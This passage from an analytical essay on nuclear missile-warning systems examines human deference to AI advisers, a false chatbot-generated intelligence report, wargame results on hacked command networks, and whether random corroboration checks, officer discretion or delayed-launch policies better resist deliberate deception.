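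Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With an AI adviser, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent among those who knew a little more, and 16 per cent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of beginner's overconfidence. The pattern fits their prediction, but the differences are small, and their statistical models explained very little of the variation in who changed their answers.

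Participants were most likely to switch when the adviser was a fully trained human. They were more likely to switch for an AI than for a human only when both advisers were still in training. Not every switch was a mistake. Participants got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft's features for themselves. When the AI gave advice in these rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI 3.9 per cent of the time, and the survey group did so 9.0 per cent of the time.

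Those percentages understate the problem because they seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. For the rounds in which it was wrong, Kahn and colleagues' statistical model gives rates of about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the public. Even these rates include people whose first answer was wrong, so they had no right answer to abandon.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that aversion was much more common than bias. Their counts don't support this conclusion well. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and about half of these, or 258, should have contained correct advice. The researchers counted 229 of these as rejections. That would mean that cadets who got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right rejected correct advice nearly nine times in ten. More likely, most had already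 given the right answer and had nothing to change.

The difference in following wrong advice is better evidence that some groups resist wrong advice more than others, but training may not be the reason. The cadets were volunteers, were better at the task, and took the test three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores and knowledge of AI but acknowledge that they cannot prove what caused the difference.

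The cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser that had finished its testing as for one that had not, while the public switched about equally often for both. Relying more on a tested adviser makes sense when the danger is an accidental error. It helps much less against deception, because tests before a system enters service can't show whether someone has since fed it false data. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review of earlier experiments, which found that people make more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. Operators would therefore be most trusting of a good warning system if an adversary had left it alone for years before trying to deceive it.

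The best-supported remedy is to encourage people to question the machine's output and verify it independently. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that designs that do this are the most effective. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

Neither experiment involved a deceiver. The researchers chose the wrong answers at random, whereas an adversary would choose ones that the officer already half expected. Participants also saw the aircraft before they heard any advice, while a warning officer may see only the machine's conclusion. Neither experiment tested the error that someone hiding a real attack would hope for, in which the officer does nothing because the machine has raised no alarm.

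### Teams that knew their network might fail

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer studied how groups behave when hackers threaten nuclear command networks. They ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, at sites including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Thailand. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear power in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and seized a border region. In the second, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces.

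The researchers told some teams that they had access to the enemy's nuclear command network and could probably stop the enemy from launching. They told some teams that the enemy had the same access to their network. The researchers chose at random whether a team was told one of these things, both or neither. The table shows how often teams put their nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis and used nuclear weapons in the second.

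| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Nuclear use, second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the enemy's network only | 41% | 21% |
| Access and a weakness of its own | 38% | 11% |
| A weakness only | 28% | none |
| Neither | 28% | none |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. All the teams that used them in the second had access to the enemy's network, so confidence in their own hacking seems to have been more dangerous than fear of being hacked. The numbers are small. If the teams were evenly divided, 21 per cent is about six teams and 11 per cent about three. The difference between those two groups could easily be chance, but if access made no difference, it is very unlikely that all nine teams would have had it.

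Among players with only a weakness, 60 per cent in the first crisis and 48 per cent in the second said the weakness had made them more cautious about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work. Their doubt differed from Petrov's, which was about the warning itself.

Some other teams responded by planning to let junior commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the launch, so that an intruder could not prevent retaliation. One team told its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network. Under that order, an intruder could trigger a nuclear response without faking any missiles. The people best placed to notice a deception might also have no part in the decision.

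The wargame did not test whether players could recognise a false warning. The players faced the threat that an intruder might stop a launch, not forge an attack, and they could trust what the organisers told them. No live opponent tried to mislead them. They had about three hours for the two crises, far longer than a missile warning would allow, and they knew that nobody would die.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

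In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, wrote for CNN that the report described the ship as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme through the Middle East, and that the military began planning to intercept it. According to a reprint of their article on the website nuclear-news (2026), military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the report and found that an analyst had produced it with a chatbot.

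The analyst had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, the kind that officers are used to trusting. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it had "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was commercial.

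The account rests on anonymous sources, and neither the command involved nor the Pentagon responded to CNN's questions. If it is accurate, a single program drew the report's conclusion from both public and secret sources, and the standard format hid how the analyst had reached it. Officers might have thought that the two kinds of sources supported the conclusion independently. This kind of software could introduce the same weakness into missile warning.

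Several of CNN's sources said young analysts are especially likely to trust AI uncritically, which seems to conflict with the results from West Point. But the tasks were very different. A cadet could compare an aircraft's wings with a guide in a few seconds. The analyst would have had to go back through the intelligence and know something about the material to check the chatbot.

People caught the error by asking where the report had come from, but only very late, and CNN does not explain what prompted them to ask. No one had set out to deceive them. If an adversary had planted a false cargo list, officials who traced the report to its source would have found a document that appeared to support it. They would then have had to check whether the document was genuine, perhaps by asking someone at the port where the ship had loaded.

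### When human judgment adds protection

An officer can be cautious without being good at detecting deception. If an officer dismisses nine warnings in ten, true and false alike, the warnings that remain are no more likely to be real than those dismissed. Suppose instead that an officer rejects nine in ten fake attacks that fool the sensors, but only one in 100 real attacks. If an adversary fools all the sensors on one day in 10,000, as in the earlier example, the officer accepts a fake attack on only one day in 100,000. To tell the two apart this well, the officer needs some information that differs between a real attack and a fake.

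People can use their knowledge of the wider situation to judge a warning. For example, a person can notice that five missiles make no sense as an opening attack, even if nobody wrote a rule about it. There is good evidence that this helps with accidental false alarms, but much weaker evidence that it helps against deception, because an adversary can wait for a crisis, when an attack would seem plausible.

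People can also ask a question that nobody planned for, as the officials did about the Chinese ship, and this is harder for a deceiver to prepare for than a fixed test. But the question helps only if someone with authority acts on the answer. Siman-Tov asked the right question in 1973, several days before the attack, but it made no difference.

Contact with someone outside the system has the strongest record. In 1979 American officers rejected a false attack warning because they had separate lines to the sensors, and in 1973 an informant abroad changed minds after months of observation at the canal had failed to. The contact must have independent information. The Cuban pilot who reported seeing a false aircraft in 1962 did not, because he was looking where the radar controllers had sent him.

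Expectation is the best-documented weakness, though much of the evidence comes from collections of successful deceptions. Controlled experiments show that people defer to machines, but the effect varies with the person and the task. The experimental evidence on time pressure is thinner. Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds gave them both less time and a worse view of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unknown.

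Lack of time also keeps people from using these advantages. The informant's warning reached Israel's leaders hours before the attack, and officials had time to question the report about the ship while forces prepared to board it. Petrov waited 23 minutes to be sure that no missiles were coming. A warning of missiles from a nearby submarine would give leaders far less time.

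## Known rules, random checks and human discretion compared

### The case for a fixed rule

A fixed corroboration rule is the simplest way for a government to decide, before any crisis, much of what officers would otherwise have to judge in a few minutes. It applies the same conditions at any hour and stops a frightened or overeager officer from skipping a step.

Engineers can also test a fixed rule thoroughly. If they simulate 3,000 false alarms and the rule confirms none of them, they can be 95 per cent confident that it would confirm fewer than about one in 1,000 alarms of that kind. An officer's judgement would be very hard to test this way, because the officer would soon realise the alarms were tests.

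Simulated alarms represent faults that the engineers thought of, but a deceiver looks for others. An adversary who knows that the rule requires a satellite report and a matching radar track can spend years preparing to fake both and ignore everything else. With a copy of the rule, the adversary could also test thousands of fakes and keep any that passed.

### What could serve as the secret key

Governments could try to keep the rule secret, but cryptographers have long distrusted that kind of protection. Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). Two of them were that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without harm, and that its users must be able to change the key at will. Kerckhoffs distrusted the secrecy of tables, code books and machines because too many people had to handle them and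 the enemy might capture a set in any battle.

The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that security should depend only on the choice of key, and that designers should treat everything else as public. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) extends this to any security system, saying that its secrets should be few and easy to replace.

A corroboration rule is a poor secret by this standard. Officers at many sites have to learn it, programmers write it into software, and it may stay in force for decades. The American requirement for two kinds of sensor is already public. A government could keep the exact thresholds secret, but if they leaked, it would have to change and retest the software.

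A choice made at the time of the warning would be a better key. The centre could keep a list of possible checks, and a device could draw several at random once an alarm began. An adversary who knew the list, the odds and how the device worked would still not know which checks to prepare for, and could not steal the draw beforehand because it would not exist yet. Power grid operators use a similar idea when they secretly alter their lines. Kerckhoffs warned that armies on a long campaign could not count on changing their keys in practice, but a device that makes a new draw at every alarm avoids that problem.

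The comparison with ciphers is imperfect. Drawing two checks at random from ten gives only 45 possible pairs, and a cipher with 45 keys would be useless because an enemy could try each one on an intercepted message. Someone faking a missile attack gets only one attempt, so even a small number of possible pairs can help.

### Ten checks, six of which the adversary can fake

Suppose a warning centre has ten possible checks and an adversary can fake six of them. A faked check always passes and the other four always expose the deception. If the rule is known and uses two of the six, the adversary passes every time. If the centre draws two checks at random, the adversary passes with probability

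(6/10) × (5/9) = 1/3.

If it draws four, the probability is

(6/10) × (5/9) × (4/8) × (3/7) = 1/14.

Extra checks also raise the chance of missing a real attack. If each check independently confirms a real attack 95 per cent of the time, two checks will both confirm it about 90 per cent of the time, and four checks will all confirm it about 81 per cent of the time.

| Procedure | Fakes that pass | Real attacks confirmed |
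|---|---|---|
| Two known checks that the adversary can fake | 100% | 90% |
| Two checks drawn at random | 33% | 90% |
| Four drawn at random, all required | 7% | 81% |
| Four drawn at random, any three required | 45% | 99% |

In the last row, the centre allows one failed check. It confirms nearly every real attack but accepts more fakes than if it had drawn only two checks and required both to pass.

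Random checks also raise the limit on how strong the evidence from agreeing sensors can be. If an adversary fools all the sensors on one day in 10,000, two random checks reduce this to one in 30,000.

The delay may be harder to accept. Suppose the ten checks take one, two, three and so on up to ten minutes, and the centre runs the ones it draws at the same time. A fixed rule could use the two quickest and finish in two minutes. The slower of two checks drawn at random would take 7 minutes 20 seconds on average, and the slowest of four nearly nine minutes. Either delay could use up all the warning of a submarine attack that Postol expects Russia's leaders to get from radar. The centre could draw only from the quick checks, but if there were six or fewer of those, the adversary might be able to prepare for all of them.

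Randomising helps in this model because the adversary can choose what to prepare, or whether to attack, after learning the rule. If physics made four of the checks impossible to fake and the centre knew which four, it should require two of those every time, because a random draw would do worse. Randomising also fails if an intruder controls a point that all ten results pass through, or the device that makes the draw.

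### Inspectors who announce their odds

Game theorists have studied a related problem in arms control, the inspection game, in which an inspector with only a few inspections tries to catch someone who would gain by breaking a rule. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends a classic version in which the inspector spreads those few inspections over a longer period.

The simplest case has two days, one inspection and one possible violation. A successful violation is worth 1 to the violator, and getting caught costs b. If the violator knows which day the inspector will come, the violator acts on the other day and gains 1. Instead, the inspector can inspect on the first day with probability p, and otherwise on the second. Violating on the first day then gains (1 − p) − pb on average. Waiting gains p, because the second day is safe only if the inspector has already been. The inspector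 does best by making these equal:

p = 1/(b + 2).

The violator's expected gain is then also 1/(b + 2). If the violator loses as much by being caught as it gains by succeeding, its expected gain is a third of what a predictable inspector would allow. If it loses ten times as much, the expected gain falls to a twelfth. If it loses nothing, the expected gain is still a half. Random checks should therefore be a much stronger deterrent to a state that expects its victim to identify it than to a hacker who expects to remain anonymous.

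Von Stengel also shows that the inspector can benefit from announcing the odds and letting a "roulette wheel" decide each day whether to inspect. The other side then has nothing to gain from a violation and obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain, whereas without the announcement it would sometimes break them. A government could likewise publish the odds of each check and keep the result of each draw secret, provided adversaries believed it would follow the result.

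### What patrols and checkpoints have shown

In 2007, Los Angeles airport police began using a program based on the same mathematics to randomise their patrols (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020, *AI for Social Impact*). The program chooses some places more often than others. If an attack on one terminal is worth 10 to the attacker, an attack on another is worth 5, and a single patrol is assigned by coin toss, the attacker can expect to gain 5 at the first terminal and 2.5 at the second. If the patrol spends two-thirds of its time at the first, the attacker can expect about 3.3 at either. A warning centre should similarly give more weight to checks that are harder to fake.

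Attacks are so rare that it is hard to tell whether such patrols prevent them. The airport police seized more guns and drugs after they adopted the program. The US Coast Guard, which used a similar program, reported more illicit activity in port without extra resources. These results suggest the patrols worked better, but neither comes from a controlled comparison.

Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, tested random ticket inspections on a Los Angeles rail line over 21 weekdays. With weighted random schedules, officers checked about 97 passengers per half hour and caught an average of 15.5 fare evaders. With schedules that gave every option equal weight, they checked about 61 and caught an average of 9.6. They caught about 16 per cent of the people they checked in both cases, so the weighted schedules seem to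 have caught more evaders by sending officers to busier places. The test was too short for passengers to learn the patterns, as Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge, so it provides little evidence about the value of being unpredictable.

Police in the Indian state of Rajasthan ran a much better test, described in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024). The researchers randomly assigned some police stations to hold drink-driving checkpoints at the single best spot, and others to rotate them among three spots on random days. The rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17 per cent and night-time deaths by 25 per cent. The fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. They also caught fewer drunk drivers per night over time, while the rotating ones did not, which suggests that drivers had learned to avoid the fixed ones.

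Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a 20-day campaign with 90 per cent of checkpoints on the favourite road would have worked better than rotation if drivers had started with accurate beliefs about how the police worked. In general, they expect randomising to work best when offenders learn quickly and have attractive alternatives. A deceiver who can study a warning rule for years before acting fits that description well.

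An opponent can learn how to beat checks that happen often. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) describe a randomised trial of inspecting vendors who sold illegal fish in Chile. Inspections worked less well when they were predictable or very frequent, because the vendors learned to exploit loopholes. An adversary who could watch a warning centre handle many small alarms might similarly learn how each check works, even if the draw remained unpredictable.

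### Random choices and unpredictable people

An officer told to "pick any two checks" would not choose at random. People who try to behave randomly are usually too predictable, according to *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum* (Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues, 2024). Their habits also differ from person to person and last at least a week, as Schulz, Baier and colleagues (2021) found in *A cognitive fingerprint in human random number generation*. They collected "random" digits from 115 people. From 300 digits, their method could tell whether two sequences came from the same person, scoring 96.5 per cent on a measure where guessing scores 50.

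An adversary with records of an officer's past choices might learn which checks that officer prefers. Someone could also influence the officer's choice, for example by making one check seem too slow for the situation.

People may also override a random choice made for them. In the Los Angeles rail test, officers could request a new schedule if they thought the current one was unproductive. They made eight requests in ten days with the equally weighted schedules and none with the weighted ones. Their judgement may well have been good, but a warning officer who could replace a slow check with a quick one would have a much stronger reason to do so. The draw can protect against deception only if the officer is not free to change it.

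A simple machine or a pair of dice can make the draw, but a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, does it poorly. *Failure to Mix* (2025) describes models that could work out the right odds for a game but then failed to follow them. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models that had to randomise without help made nearly the same choice every time. With an external random-number tool, they followed prescribed odds closely, but the tool did not ensure that they chose the right odds themselves. A warning centre could avoid both problems if engineers calculated the odds in advance and a separate device made the draw.

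Officers' discretion is useful because of their judgement, not their unpredictability.

### Waiting for evidence that is costly to fake

Some evidence is convincing because faking it would be almost as hard as causing the real event. The clearest example is a nuclear explosion on the country's own territory. An intruder might forge a report from a detonation sensor, but could not make phone calls to a city go unanswered or create the damage that people nearby would see. With enough time, leaders could check through channels independent of the warning network.

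Even a real explosion does not prove who caused it. *Prove It* (McDonnell, 2018) describes the crash of an American bomber in Greenland, which could have set off a nuclear explosion at an American base and been mistaken for the start of a Soviet attack. A third party with a single weapon could create similar confusion on purpose. Evidence of many explosions at military targets would be much harder to explain as an accident or the work of a third party.

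Waiting for this evidence conflicts with launch under attack, the option of firing missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them. *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) proposes an alternative called "decide under attack". Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, wants the president to be able to order a response that would begin a few hours later. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the order. If the attack was real and killed the president, submarines, bombers and any surviving land-based missiles would carry out the order.

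The proposal is meant to prevent both launching in response to a false warning and failing to respond to a real attack because the president was unsure. Winnefeld would keep the option of launching immediately if the president was certain, but a deceiver who had satisfied every check would be trying to create that certainty.

*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) goes further and would replace launch under attack with a delayed launch. The paper applies this idea directly to deception by terrorists or other third parties. The delay would give officers time to compare more sensors or confirm that weapons had landed. Launch under attack leaves about 25 minutes in an intercontinental attack for detection, assessment and the president's decision, because the launch itself takes at least five.

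A delayed launch order creates a new danger because the forces will launch if nobody cancels it. Winnefeld considers a mistaken launch extremely unlikely because it would require a false warning, a launch order, and then the loss of either the whole command network or the president with no successor available. That judgment treats the failures as unrelated, but an intruder might cause both the false warning and the loss of communications. If a false warning led to a delayed order once in 10,000 years, and communications independently failed at the wrong moment one time in 10,000, the combination would occur once in 100 million years. If an intruder who caused the warning had a one in ten chance of also blocking the cancellation, the combination would occur once in 100,000 years.

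Falcone and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but reply that other means of communication would still work, since no weapons would have landed, and that there would be time to use them. The intruder would have to block every one of them for several hours. A leader could avoid the danger entirely by waiting and giving no order, but then an enemy who killed the leader might prevent a response.

### Would waiting invite an attack?

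The main objection to waiting is that it could make a first strike more attractive. In War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* (2023), Adam Lowther and Derek Williams argue that as long as the United States might launch early, Russia cannot know whether its warheads will hit full or empty silos, so it would have to attack nearly all the silos at once. If the United States were certain to wait, they argue, Russia could strike, use satellites to see which silos had survived, and strike again, so it would need fewer weapons for the first wave.

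Lowther and Williams also doubt that the other forces would survive. Bombers are not on daily nuclear alert, submarines in port are easy targets, and an attack would probably begin by blinding the satellites and disrupting the command network. A president who waited for more evidence might have worse information and fewer ways to respond.

Lowther and Williams were replying to Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp's article *Launch Under Attack* (2023), which called for ending the option to launch under attack. According to the reply, Montoya's simulations suggested that at least 100 of the 400 American land-based missiles would survive a Russian attack. Three former heads of US Strategic Command have also argued for ending the policy.

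McDonnell's answer to fears of a surprise attack relies more on submarines. Submarines at sea are hard to find and could destroy any attacker even if every bomber and land-based missile were lost, so he doubts that any leader would risk an attack. Falcone and colleagues add that waiting could strengthen deterrence in one respect. An enemy might combine a real attack with computer intrusions, hoping that a confused president would do nothing. The enemy would have less reason to try this if a delayed response would go ahead anyway.

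Both sides compare safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that rarely line up. Lowther and Williams point out that another layer worked in every past false alarm. But those alarms were accidents, and an adversary would look for holes that line up.

The choice depends partly on what each mistake would cost. Launching immediately makes sense only if

odds that the attack is real > (harm of launching on a false warning) / (harm of delaying a justified response).

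A delay does relatively little harm if submarines can still retaliate. If a mistaken launch is, for example, 1,000 times as harmful as a delay, the odds of an attack must exceed 1,000 to one to justify launching. In the earlier example of a crisis, two agreeing sensors put those odds at only ten to one. For a country whose forces probably would not survive, a delay would be much more harmful and the required odds much lower. The case for waiting is therefore strong for the United States as long as its submarines stay hidden and can receive orders, but weaker for a state without such forces.

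### Four arrangements compared

Officers could also have the power to veto a warning that satisfies the rule, but not to confirm one that fails it. The table compares this arrangement with the others, using the same illustrative checks and the capable officer described earlier, who rejects nine in ten fakes that fool the sensors and one in 100 real attacks.

| Arrangement | Fakes accepted | Real attacks missed | Delay | Ease of testing |
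|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, two known checks | 100% | 10% | 2 minutes | Easy |
| Two random checks | 33% | 10% | About 7 minutes on average | Moderate, because there are 45 possible pairs |
| Officer's discretion alone | 10% | 1% | No fixed limit | Hard |
| Fixed rule with officer's veto | 10% | 11% | 2 minutes, plus the officer's time | Easy for the rule, hard for the veto |

Discretion alone appears to do best only because of the assumption about the officer. Nobody has measured how often warning officers recognise deliberate fakes. With a less accurate officer, discretion alone could accept 50 per cent of fakes and miss 10 per cent of real attacks. The table also leaves out false alarms from a single faulty sensor. A fixed rule stops these, but an officer with full discretion might confirm one in a crisis.

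An officer who can only veto confirmations can't add false ones, so the engineers' tests of the rule still give a valid upper limit on how many false warnings the system confirms. But the officer also can't confirm a real warning that fails the rule, and an adversary hiding an attack could try to persuade the officer to veto a real warning. With the less capable officer, the fixed rule with a veto would miss 19 per cent of real attacks.

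One way to reduce that danger is to send leaders every serious warning, clearly labeled, including those that fail the rule or that an officer has vetoed. Leaders could then take shelter or prepare a delayed response, and the rule would govern only an immediate launch. They would still have to avoid preparations that could alarm the other side.

A centre could also combine the arrangements by always requiring the two kinds of sensor, which protects against accidents, drawing two more checks at random from the other eight, and letting an officer veto the result. In the model, an adversary who can fake both required checks can also fake four of the other eight, and would pass the centre's four checks about 21 per cent of the time. Drawing all four at random would reduce this to 7 per cent, but some draws would leave out the satellites or the radars. The capable officer's veto would cut the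 21 per cent to about 2 per cent.

The combined procedure would fail to confirm about one real attack in five. That would be a serious fault if an unconfirmed attack went unanswered, but much less serious if leaders could wait for detonations and still respond. A country whose forces can survive an attack can therefore adopt a much stricter rule.
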